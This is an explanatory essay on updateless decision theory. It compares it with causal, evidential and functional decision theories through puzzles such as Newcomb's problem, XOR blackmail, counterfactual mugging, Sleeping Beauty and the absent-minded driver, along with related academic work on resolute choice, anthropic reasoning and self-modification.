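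Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with the full box in place of the rescue. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the vivid picture of death in the desert, or the wrongness of betraying a rescuer, explains the difference. Critics answer that some of FDT's verdicts are much harder to accept when the agent has to give up more than $1,000.

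### Playing against an exact copy

Updatelessness does not help in a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its exact copy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the two players decide in separate rooms. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent defects because it reasons that defecting earns it an extra $1,000 whatever the copy does. The copy reasons the same way, so each receives $1,000. An evidential agent cooperates because its cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

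An updateless causal agent still defects. Neither player observes anything before choosing, so there is no observation to ignore, and choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. MacDermott and colleagues note that the same holds for a game against a copy whenever each player makes one choice without observing anything. In the physical graph, the shared source code is a common cause of both players' rules, so intervening on one rule does not change the other. In the logical graph, the intervention changes the code's output wherever it runs, so the copy's rule changes too. The functional agent therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates.

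The updateless causal agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor studies the agent's rule, which makes the rule a physical cause of the forecast. This result depends on when the predictor studied the rule, as two cases in Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) show. In both, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the researcher and a wealthy trading program $150 million each unless the program pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only when confident that the program will pay. In the first case, the program's present rule causes the researcher's forecast, so an updateless causal program would refuse to pay, and the researcher doesn't release the virus. In the second, the researcher forecasts from a stolen copy of the program's original source code. Nothing the program does now physically affects how that copy behaves,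 so the program reasons that it can't influence whether the virus is released, and that paying costs less if it is. The researcher foresees that the program will pay and releases the virus, and the program pays. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that UDT needs to account for logical consequences as well as choose among policies.

### Paying for good news

Evidential agents have a different weakness, which Soares and Fallenstein showed with another blackmail case. Yudkowsky and Soares retell it as XOR blackmail, named after the "exclusive or" of logic. A predictor, assumed infallible for simplicity, finds out whether the agent's house has termites and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 on receiving a letter. It sends the letter only if the house has termites or the agent would pay, but not both. The letter explains all this and asks for the money. The chance of termites is 1%, and repairs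 would cost $10,000.

| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | Letter comes; agent loses $100 | No letter; agent loses $10,000 | $199 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | No letter; agent loses nothing | Letter comes; agent loses $10,000 | $100 |

Both policies lead to the same 1% chance of termites, and paying adds 0.99 × $100 = $99 to the expected cost. An evidential agent holding the letter pays anyway because, given the letter, paying implies that the house is sound and the loss is $100, while refusing implies termites and a loss of $10,000. The predictor can therefore collect $100 from it in 99 cases out of 100. In Soares and Fallenstein's original, the threat was a 0.4% chance of a scandal costing $150 million, and the demand was $100 million. The policy of paying costs $100.2 million in expectation there, against $0.6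 million for refusing.

Defenders of EDT often argue that an agent with enough self-knowledge stops treating its own act as evidence about the world. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this does not help here, because the evidential agent pays even when it already knows it will.

Causal and functional agents both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. The causal agent takes the letter as given and sees that paying cannot remove termites. It concludes that the letter would have come even if it had paid, which would mean that an infallible predictor had made a mistake. The functional agent concludes that, given termites, no letter would have come if it had paid. Its refusal affects how often it receives the letter but not how often it has termites. The best policy here lowers the chance of a letter from 99% to 1%, whereas with the transparent boxes the best policy raises the chance of a full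 box from 1% to 99%.

An updateless evidential agent also refuses. It chooses the rule that would be the best news from the prior, before any letter has linked its payment to the state of the house, and that is the rule that costs $100.

Evidential agents can pay for good news even without a predictor. Isaacs and Levinstein imagine captors who have tossed a fair coin and will torture John if it landed tails. In each of two rounds a light flashes, with a 90% chance of matching the coin, red for tails and green for heads. When John sees red, he may pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, and after each round the captors erase his memory of it. If his policy is not to pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If his policy is to pay, the red light may be one he paid for in an earlier round and forgot, so the chance is between 50% and 90%. An evidential agent in John's position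 therefore pays for the better news, although the coin has already landed. This calculation relies on a disputed view of how to weigh evidence when one may have forgotten an earlier round. An updateless agent does not pay, because it evaluates policies from the prior, where the chance of torture is 50% under either one.

### The verdicts together

| | Newcomb's problem | Exact copy | Transparent boxes | XOR blackmail |
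|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Cooperate | Two boxes | Pay |
| CDT | Two boxes | Defect | Two boxes | Refuse |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Cooperate | Two boxes | Refuse |
| Updateless EDT | One box | Cooperate | One box | Refuse |
| Updateless CDT | One box | Defect | One box | Refuse |
| FDT and UDT | One box | Cooperate | One box | Refuse |

The entry for updateful FDT under XOR blackmail is the least certain. MacDermott and colleagues say only that this theory and EDT intuitively disagree about the case, which implies that updateful FDT refuses to pay.

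Updateless EDT matches FDT in every column. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to differ only on problems such as the smoking lesion, which philosophers suspect are badly posed. Updateless EDT is also easier to apply, because an agent could estimate what it needs by watching how similar agents fare under different rules. Updateless CDT would require an experiment that assigned rules to agents at random. FDT would require knowing what the world would be like if a given program returned something else everywhere it runs, and MacDermott and colleagues know of no experiment that would reveal this.

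Where UDT belongs on the grid is partly a matter of interpretation. MacDermott and colleagues read Dai as intending an evidential theory in which the agent regards itself as an algorithm. They still prefer to place UDT in the functional column, because it appears to recommend smoking in the lesion problem and its intended notion of dependence seems to be the same as FDT's. They add that neither theory is defined formally enough for a strict comparison.

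Timeless decision theory is harder to classify. Soares and Fallenstein credit Yudkowsky, and independently the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, with the idea that an agent should imagine changing the output of its algorithm, not just the movement of its body. That makes the theory functional. It doesn't imply paying in counterfactual mugging, which suggests that it is updateful, but Yudkowsky held that it handled Parfit's hitchhiker. An updateful FDT agent would keep the driver's $1,000 by the same reasoning that leads it to take both transparent boxes. Timeless decision theory therefore seems to be partly updateless, without a general rule for when to disregard an observation.

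### Relatives in academic philosophy

Philosophers had studied conflicts between good plans and good individual acts long before Dai's post. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem as a series of choices that serves a person badly, even though each one seems well suited to her concerns. Meacham discusses an example from the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne that involves no predictor. Satan offers Eve half an apple, then half of what remains, and so on without end, all within two minutes. Each piece gives her utility equal to its fraction of the apple, but she loses 10 units if she accepts infinitely many. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting any given piece makes her better off, so she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

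In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen distinguished three ways to face such a series. A myopic chooser considers each choice separately. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and acts in advance to keep them from doing harm, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. A resolute chooser settles on a plan and then follows it in her later choices. A resolute Eve decides to take a hundred pieces and stops after a hundred.

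Resolute choice and UDT agree when the agent has already settled on the best plan. In counterfactual mugging, the agent first hears of the game after the toss, so a resolute chooser has no earlier resolution to keep, whereas an updateless agent doesn't need one. Some readings of resolute choice are closer to UDT because they have the agent follow the resolution it would have made if it had considered the game beforehand. Even then, a resolute chooser has no particular reason to treat an exact copy's decision as depending on its own.

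Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, asked how an agent's aim is related to its reasons for acting. As MacIntosh (2022) describes Gauthier's view, an act is rational if it comes from whichever way of deliberating makes the agent's life go best. Like UDT, this judges an act by the general disposition behind it. But Gauthier added a condition that UDT lacks, that it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects to end up worse off than if one had never formed it. This condition allows the hitchhiker to pay, because without the intention to pay it would have died in the desert. It rules out paying in counterfactual mugging after tails, because the agent would still have its $100 if it had never been willing to pay. It also rules out carrying out some failed threats. If someone threatens retaliation that would also harm her, and the attack she hoped to deter comes anyway, retaliating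 would leave her worse off than if she had never made the threat. An updateless agent retaliates if that policy had the highest expected utility from the prior.

The standard account of strategies, as Spohn, in *Strategic Rationality*, presents it, looks much like UDT1.1. A strategy s is a policy, and the agent follows one that maximises

EU(s) = Σ U(sₓ, x) × P(x; sₓ)

Here x is a course of events, sₓ is the series of acts that s prescribes in it, and P(x; sₓ) is the probability of x if the agent performs those acts. But Spohn also requires events before an act to be independent of that act, which rules out the predictors in this literature. The formula also cannot represent Omega's forecast after heads, because the probabilities depend only on the acts the agent performs, not on what it would have done after tails.

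Spohn's own proposal is broader: a strategy should respond to the beliefs and desires that the agent will have later, and the agent should rank its possible future selves. Information and education lead to a superior self, which the agent seeks out, while forgetting and brainwashing lead to an inferior one, which it guards against. By this ranking, the self that has seen the coin land tails is superior to the one that had not, because it knows more, but an updateless agent does not defer to it.

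Meacham's cohesive decision theory is the closest relative. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had defended standard decision theory by arguing that Eve's only trouble is her inability to bind herself. Meacham replied that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem, and that a decision theory should also do well in the original one. The agent in cohesive decision theory acts as it would have bound itself to act, by following a strategy that maximises

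Σ c₀(w; s) × u₀(w)

The sum runs over possible worlds w, and c₀ and u₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. The theory is a form of updateless EDT if c₀(w; s) is the probability of w conditional on the agent's following s, and a form of updateless CDT if c₀(w; s) is read causally. Meacham thought it arbitrary to use whatever beliefs an agent happened to start with, and preferred the probabilities it ought to have with no evidence. Unlike a resolute chooser, the agent needs no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment.

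Cohesive decision theory has no notion of the agent as an algorithm. Its causal version would defect against an exact copy of itself. It would also take both boxes if the predictor had made its forecast before the agent was born, because the agent's strategy could not have influenced the forecast.

The theory also allows Eve to stop taking pieces but doesn't require her to. No finite number of pieces is best, because one more is always slightly better, so Meacham allows any strategy that comes close enough to the limit. Taking another piece is always part of some such strategy, so Eve could go on forever by switching from one strategy to the next. She would avoid this by picking one strategy and keeping to it, as a UDT1.1 agent does when it breaks ties by a fixed order.

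Meacham acknowledged that cohesive decision theory also has odd results. An alcoholic likes the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going. UDT1.1 has the same problem if the agent cannot rely on itself to carry out its policy, because it scores each policy as if the agent will follow it throughout.

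## Can an agent that updates reach the same choices by reasoning about which copy it is?

The causal agent in counterfactual mugging refuses to pay because it has been told the coin landed tails and believes it is the agent whose money is at stake. But if Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent, the simulation is also told "tails". An agent that cannot tell whether it is the simulation may have an ordinary causal reason to pay, so it may reach UDT's answer while still updating.

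### Self-locating belief

A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world is like. The standard test case is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put her to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, wake her again on Tuesday, after using a drug to erase her memory of Monday. When she wakes, how probable should she think heads is?

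Halfers answer 1/2 because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Their rule gives each possible course of events its prior probability, then divides that probability equally among the awakenings it contains. Thirders answer 1/3 because, over many repetitions, one awakening in three follows heads. Their rule makes the probability of being in a situation proportional to the number of times the agent expects to be in it. The literature also calls the halfer rule the self-sampling assumption and the thirder rule the self-indication assumption.

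### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) uses a puzzle to show how such beliefs affect plans. A man in a bar plans his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The intersections look the same, and he will not remember whether he has already passed one, so he must follow the same rule at both.

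If he continues with probability p at each intersection, the plan is worth

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

This is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. If he can't randomise, his best option is never to exit, which gives a payoff of 1.

Now suppose he is at an intersection and expects to follow this plan. He always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two times in three, so by the thirder rule he is at the first with probability 3/5. If he holds fixed what he would do at the other intersection, his options are worth:

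- Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The two are equal, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that an optimal plan always passes this test if the agent has thirder beliefs.

By the halfer rule, he is at the first intersection with probability 2/3. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he would rather continue than keep to the plan. He could fix this by treating his choices at the two intersections as one, as an evidential agent does. The halfer rule weights each possible night by its prior probability, so he would be maximising 4p − 3p² again. A thirder who treats the choices as one counts the nights with two intersections twice, once in his beliefs and once in the effect of his choice. A reader of Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* worked through this different mistake. The table gives the probability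 of continuing that each kind of driver settles on, with its value as judged from the bar.

| | Holds the other choice fixed | Treats both choices as one |
|---|---|---|
| **Thirder** | 0.67, worth 1.33 | 0.53, worth 1.28 |
| **Halfer** | 0.74, worth 1.32 | 0.67, worth 1.33 |

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) gives a starker case of double counting. At each awakening, Beauty chooses Left, which pays 5 if the coin landed heads, or Right, which pays 2 if it landed tails. On Sunday, Left has an expected value of 1/2 × 5 = 2.5 and Right has an expected value of 1/2 × 2 × 2 = 2. An evidential thirder values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3, and so chooses Right.

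Causal halfers can lose money too. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet, in a problem with the same structure as Beauty's, that pays $1.10 after heads and costs $1 after tails. A causal halfer accepts it at every awakening, and so wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half.

Piccione and Rubinstein still regarded the driver's problem as a paradox, because he might instead reconsider his whole rule at the intersection while keeping his belief about where he is. The only rule he would not then change is to exit with probability 5/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when calculated at the bar. They found both ways of reasoning appealing. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the two stages differ but do not conflict. Dai asked in his post why the driver should not simply recompute the plan he would have made in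 the bar and carry it out, which is what UDT does. That calculation does not use the probability that he is at the first intersection. A commenter on the post granted that this works but found it unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

### The simulation argument for paying

Suppose Omega simulates the agent only if the coin lands heads, and tells the simulation that it landed tails. The prior then contains two equally likely situations in which an agent hears "tails": being the simulation after heads, and being the real agent after tails. Hearing "tails" does not distinguish them, so an updateful agent gives each a probability of 1/2. If it is the simulation, paying causes the real agent to receive $10,000. If it is the real agent, paying costs $100. Paying is therefore better by

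1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950

which is exactly the advantage of the paying policy as judged from the prior. If Omega runs the simulation whichever way the coin lands, there are three situations with a probability of 1/3 each, and the advantage falls to $3,300. The decision is the same.

The argument assumes the simulation cares what happens to the real agent. A simulation that wanted money only for itself would gain nothing by paying.

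It also assumes that Omega's forecast involves something the agent could be, such as a simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) suggests that an agent might identify with a forecast even if nobody runs a simulation, on the view that anything certain to behave exactly as the agent does should count as a copy. The paper also shows how to treat an imperfect predictor. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 75% of the time, the predictor might simulate the agent half the time and otherwise fill the opaque box at random. A thirder then gives probability 1/3 to being the simulation and a halfer gives 1/4, and either is more than enough for a causal agent to take one box.

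### How far the argument extends

Cooper and colleagues asked whether every problem of this kind has a suitable set of self-locating beliefs. In their framework, the agent chooses a probability for each of a finite number of actions. The world contains "dependants", such as predictors and twins, whose probabilities are functions of the agent's. These functions need not come from simulation. The main results are for an agent with only one possible observation, and an appendix extends them to several observations.

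Their running example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. If she cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate at each awakening with probability

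1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This probability would result if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea at each awakening, then did what most of them did with probability 5/6 and the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were seven of her, six of them simulations. Cooperating loses her 2 if she is the real Dorothea, but if she is a simulation, it may decide the majority and win 3 for the real one.

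An exact model of this kind exists only if the dependence function is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. That excludes a dependant that cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the agent cooperates half the time and 0 when it never cooperates. However many times the dependant samples an agent that cooperates half the time, it may by chance see only defections, and it would then have to defect, as it does against an agent that never cooperates. Cooper and colleagues offer two extensions. If the dependence function is continuous, models with more and more simulations approach it, and their best policies approach those of the original problem. If the function is differentiable, the agent can use a model that is accurate only for small departures from the policy it expects to follow.

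They also give a version without simulations, which they call generalised generalised thirding. The agent's probability of being a given dependant is proportional to

ρ × (expected number of times the dependant acts)

where the weight ρ reflects how strongly the dependant's policy responds to small changes in the agent's. In a second version of the twins' problem, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random 20% of the time, and Theodora cooperates at each awakening with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). With one suitable choice of weights, Dorothea gives probability 1/6 to being herself and 5/6 to being Theodora. Cooperating then gains 5/6 × 0.2 × 3 = 1/2 and costs 1/6 × 2 = 1/3, so she cooperates. Always cooperating is also the ex ante optimal policy.

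The theorems have the same form for exact simulation, local simulation and the simulation-free version. A causal agent may settle on a policy if and only if the slope of ex ante expected utility at that policy is zero or negative in the direction of every action. The ex ante optimal policy always meets this condition, because a positive slope toward any action would mean that a better policy exists.

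The results fail if the dependence function can be discontinuous, as it is for a predictor that treats any randomising as two-boxing. Cooper and colleagues prove that some such problems have a single best policy that a causal agent will not follow under any reasonable self-locating beliefs. By reasonable they mean, roughly, that the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy that might exist and none to being in a situation that cannot arise.

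The results also require the agent and its copies to randomise independently. Suppose an agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes, and a predictor has put $3 in whichever box a simulation of the agent did not take, or in a random box if the simulation took neither. If the agent and the simulation can toss separate coins, choosing a box at random earns $0.50 on average. If their choices always match, any box the agent takes will be empty, so it should take nothing. But a causal agent that thinks the simulation will take nothing expects an average profit of $0.50 from either box, so it cannot settle on taking nothing.

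Even where the theorems hold, the agent's beliefs can be strange. Twins whose shoes differ in colour can each see which twin they are. If this rules out being the other twin, the causal agent defects. Cooper and colleagues therefore let an agent assign probability to situations that its observations seem to exclude. The agent must also know the dependence functions before it can form these beliefs, and with that knowledge it could calculate the best policy directly. The method adds a causal justification for following that policy.

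### When the best policy is only one of those permitted

The theorems guarantee that a causal agent may follow the best policy, not that it will. In the first version of the twins' problem, three policies pass the test:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Ex ante expected utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The middle one is the worst policy available. It passes because the slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

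With different payoffs, the driver can get stuck making the wrong choice. If the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2, he should always continue. But if he expects to exit at every intersection, he infers that he is at the first one and that, if he continued, he would take the second exit and get 0, so he exits.

The same can happen in counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega demands $101 on tails and offers $100 on heads, so paying loses 50 cents on average. After heads, Omega runs two simulations and gives the $100 only if both pay. An agent that expects to pay has a 2/3 chance of being a simulation, and it assumes the other simulation will pay. It values paying at 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33, so it pays. An agent that expects to refuse also has no reason to change. An agent using UDT1.1 compares the two policies and refuses.

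*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* proves that telling whether any policy reaches a given expected utility is NP-complete, and so probably infeasible in large problems. It notes that the permitted policies, those that are stable for a causal agent, are much better suited to optimisation algorithms.

### Probabilities or preferences?

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, proposed to do without self-locating probabilities. At each awakening, Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should she pay? If she wants to raise as much money as possible for a cause, a price of £x gives an expected profit, judged on Sunday, of

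1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − (3/2)x

so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she instead cares about the average welfare of her awakenings, the two purchases after tails count as one, the expected profit is 1/2 − x, and her limit is £1/2. The first Beauty bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer, although both use the same prior and neither has formed a belief about which day it is.

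A selfish agent's limit can be either £2/3 or £1/2, depending on whom she counts as herself. Armstrong imagines that tails creates two identical people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, while heads creates only one of them. If Sleeping Beauty cares only about the physical person she is, she ignores losses in a world that contains only Snow White and will pay up to £2/3. If she would regard a lone Snow White as herself, she counts those losses too and will pay only up to £1/2.

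Armstrong argues that the usual reasons for assigning a unique probability fail in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Long-run frequencies, for example, depend on whether one counts awakenings or experiments. Beauty's bets do not reveal her beliefs either, since a causal thirder and an evidential halfer generally make the same bets.

Armstrong introduced "self-confirming linkings" to cover agents that are not identical. A linking restricts the decisions that two agents can jointly make, and it is self-confirming if it becomes true when both agents believe it. For identical agents, "we will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "we will decide differently" is not, because they will decide alike even if both believe they won't. An agent following anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities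 of the possible worlds. Armstrong describes this theory as the anthropic version of UDT. It needs a further rule for dividing gains between agents that differ.

UDT also implies that rival theories of anthropic probability amount to different preferences about copies. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai asked whether this is right or only seems to avoid the problem, and where such preferences come from. Someone who has never wondered whether she cares about the total or the average welfare of her copies may have no settled preference.

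### Caring about oneself in particular

People also seem to have indexical values, which are preferences they can state only with words like "I" and "now". A person may want the money to go to her, not just to someone exactly like her. Dai says such values are not reflectively consistent, meaning an agent with them would want to change them. Armstrong's discussion of selfish copies suggests why. On Sunday, Beauty may want her Monday self to give up a chocolate so that her Tuesday self can have three. On Monday, if she does not care about a self that will not remember her, she would rather eat the chocolate. The Sunday self therefore has a reason to bind the Monday self, as in other cases of dynamic inconsistency, but here the inconsistency comes from a change in whom "I" refers to.

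UDT avoids this conflict by leaving out indexical values. Its utility function scores histories, which don't identify anyone as "me", so it can give extra weight to the person in room 1 but not to whoever is doing the calculation.

Beauty could try to translate her selfishness into this form by replacing "me" with a description of herself. In Armstrong's example, two nationalists both believe in "my country, right or wrong" and may be identical except for where they live. If each replaces "my country" with the country's name, they no longer have the same values. Copies of Beauty that replaced "me" in this way would each have stable preferences but would want different things, so UDT1.1 could no longer be relied on to coordinate them. Dai considers the problem of how to handle indexical values unsolved.

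## What is the case for never updating, and how much of it has been proved?

A common argument for updatelessness starts from what an agent would do if it could rewrite its own decision procedure:

1. In some problems, an updateful agent can foresee that its later choices will leave it worse off than another policy would.
2. If it could rewrite its decision procedure beforehand, it would do so.
3. The procedure it would choose is an updateless one.
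4. A sound decision procedure would not call for its own replacement, so a sound agent is updateless from the start.

Counterfactual mugging illustrates the first two steps. Before the toss, the policy of paying is better by $4,950 on average, so an agent that expects to refuse would gain that much by rewriting itself to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the fourth step by arguing that it would be strange if people had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their loved ones to keep them from adopting it and doing worse.

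### Is it a fault to foresee doing worse?

Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept that a rational agent may be inconsistent over time. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Wolfgang Schwarz gives a reason for this view, using Arif Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance case. The case has an empty transparent box and an opaque box that holds $100 if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box. After choosing, but before seeing inside the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

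| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, then bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, then bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, then bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, then bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

When a causal agent reaches the bet, it will bet that the predictor was right. If it knows this in advance and thinks the predictor expected one box, it takes one box, because $125 is better than $25. Yet the plan in the last row pays $50 more than the plan in the first row, whatever the predictor expected. Schwarz denies that the agent has done anything wrong, because it controls only the choice in front of it and should treat its later choices like those of another person. Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would likewise have done better by cooperating, but neither could bring that about alone.

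Newcomb Insurance doesn't count against updating, because the agent learns nothing relevant between its two choices. UDT would also choose the plan in the first row. With a nearly infallible predictor, the four plans pay about $125, $75, $25 and −$25. The last plan looks better than the first only to an agent that holds the prediction fixed when comparing them.

Sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts its later behaviour and plans around it, raises a different difficulty for the first step. If a sophisticated agent hears about counterfactual mugging before the toss, it foresees that it will refuse to pay on tails, so it never plans to pay. Philosophers usually call an agent dynamically inconsistent if it makes a plan and later departs from it. This agent keeps to its plan when it refuses, so it is dynamically consistent without paying.

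Dai replied that such an agent would still not recommend its own decision procedure. If someone offered it a new procedure before the toss, it would choose one that pays on tails. Philosophers call a decision theory self-recommending if an agent that uses it to choose among decision theories may choose that same theory. As Soares and Fallenstein point out, CDT fails this test, and sophisticated choice seems to fail it too, though that may depend on how one interprets it.

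Whether failing the test matters depends on whether an agent's earlier judgement has any authority over its later one. The philosopher Brian Hedden holds that it has none. On his "time-slice" view of rationality, a person's selves at different times are related to each other as different people are. A group can predictably do badly even though none of its members is irrational, and so can a series of selves. Someone who accepts this can grant the first three steps and reject the fourth.

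### What would the agent turn into?

The third step is false for a causal agent. Suppose it rewrites itself at 7 a.m. It can influence only what happens afterwards, so Soares and Fallenstein conclude that it will choose a procedure that ranks actions by the effects of a choice made at 7 a.m. The new agent takes one box if a predictor examines it at 8 a.m., because the rewrite affects the forecast, but takes both if the predictor examined the old agent at 6 a.m. Arbital calls this successor by its usual name, *Son of CDT*. It does better than CDT, but it isn't UDT, which takes one box in both cases.

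An evidential agent need not choose an updateless successor either. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* shows this with an example. Alice and Bob each build an agent, and each agent then decides whether to pay $1 to send the other's builder $10. Each builder can deploy either an agent that always refuses or an updateless evidential agent. Alice thinks that Bob is 50% likely to deploy the updateless kind and that two updateless agents would almost certainly act alike. Her updateless agent would therefore pay, because it would value paying at 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 and refusing at about nothing.

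But Alice also thinks that her choice of agent is no evidence about what Bob or his agent will do. She therefore expects an agent that pays to cost her $1 and gain her nothing, so she deploys the one that refuses. Finnveden suspects that, in general, an evidential agent wants its successor to help those whose decisions were correlated with its own, rather than those whose decisions are correlated with the successor's. The example assumes that neither side can observe or predict the other. If each agent could see what the other's builder had deployed, the updateless agent would be a much better choice.

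Another question is which prior the rewritten agent would use. Anthony DiGiovanni and Dai discussed this in the comments on DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. DiGiovanni accepted that an agent may have good reason to stop updating, but only relative to the probabilities it has when it makes the change, which already reflect what it has learned. In Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, a rewrite would come too late because the agent already knows that the coin landed tails. Its successor would give heads a probability of zero and refuse to pay.

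Dai objected that most agents in the universe will probably descend from ones that stopped updating long ago, and that it would be odd for updating to be correct if almost nobody does it. DiGiovanni replied that those agents had predecessors who bound them not to update, and that he has no such predecessor. Dai then imagined a person who decides to become updateless and thinks he would have done so at 15 if he had known about the idea. Dai asked why this person should not correct the accident of not having known by acting as if he had. DiGiovanni saw no mistake to correct, because Dai was asking him to adopt a hypothetical predecessor's viewpoint instead of his own.

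The self-modification argument therefore supports becoming updateless about what one has yet to learn. To support paying in Nesov's original case, it needs the further premise that an agent should act as it would have committed itself to act, even if it never had the chance to commit. MacDermott and colleagues observe that an agent that does this gets the same results as one that had actually committed itself. DiGiovanni would agree, but would deny that he should try to improve those results, which are averaged over branches he knows he is not in.

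### Advice or design

In 2026 Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, defended UDT with an argument that depends on how a decision problem is defined. If decision theory gives advice, a problem consists of an agent's beliefs, desires and available actions at one moment. If decision theory is about design, it studies the decision procedure, which takes such a situation and returns an action. A decision problem is then a function that takes a whole procedure and returns an outcome, possibly with some randomness. The function can call the procedure more than once, as Omega does to make a forecast, but it can't read the procedure's code.

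Some philosophers see no real conflict between the theories, because UDT identifies the best policy while CDT and EDT identify the best act. Demski disagrees. He thinks of an agent as a collection of decisions that serve a common purpose, as an animal's organs do, and believes that good advice should not make those decisions work against one another.

The design view also lets us check whether an agent with a given procedure can face a given problem at all. In the smoking lesion problem, suppose half the population smokes, and 80% of smokers but only 20% of non-smokers have the lesion, so half of all people have it. If everyone had the causal agent's procedure and the same taste for smoking, they would all smoke, and 50% of smokers would have the lesion, not 80%. A causal agent that knows how it decides must therefore conclude either that the 80% figure is wrong or that it describes people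 unlike itself. The problem as described can't include a causal agent, although one can still advise an agent that believes the figure applies to it.

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes seems to have the same defect, because an agent that would take both boxes never sees a full one if Omega predicts perfectly. Yet we can easily say what happens to any procedure in this problem. Omega runs the procedure on the input "the box is full" and uses the answer to decide whether to fill the box. Demski proposed two conditions that might separate sound problems from defective ones.

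Observation calibration requires the beliefs that come with each observation to match the true probabilities given that observation. The condition doesn't apply to observations with a probability of zero, so Omega can ask what the agent would do on seeing a full box even if the agent will never see one. The transparent boxes problem meets the condition for every decision procedure, but the smoking lesion problem doesn't meet it for CDT.

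Subjective-state calibration is stricter. It requires the agent's confidence in a belief to match how often that belief is true across all the problem's calls to the procedure, including hypothetical ones. Omega must therefore consult an agent that knows it may be in a hypothetical and gives that possibility the right probability, rather than one that feels sure the box is full when it isn't. Such an agent has the information it needs to choose well while updating, like the agents in the previous section that think they may be simulations.

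If observation calibration is the right condition, and we judge procedures by their average results, UDT is optimal. Demski leans towards observation calibration because it seems more general. Essentially any problem that meets the stricter condition can be redescribed to meet this looser one, while the reverse seems to require limits on what predictors can do. He also said he might come to see the two as equally general. But averaging a procedure's results over all the worlds a problem can produce already counts branches that the agent knows it is not in, and updateful theorists dispute that those branches should count.

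Another dispute is whether calibration is a fair requirement. Some defenders of EDT appeal to self-knowledge with the "tickle defence": an agent that notices its urge to smoke already has the bad news. As *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) recounts, the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms argued in the early 1980s that this kind of defence fails. Lewis granted that a fully rational agent could not face a Newcomb problem if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought decision theory should also guide people who lack self-knowledge. Demski replies that a designer has no reason to build in such a flaw, and that an agent can learn how it behaves even if it can't observe its own motives.

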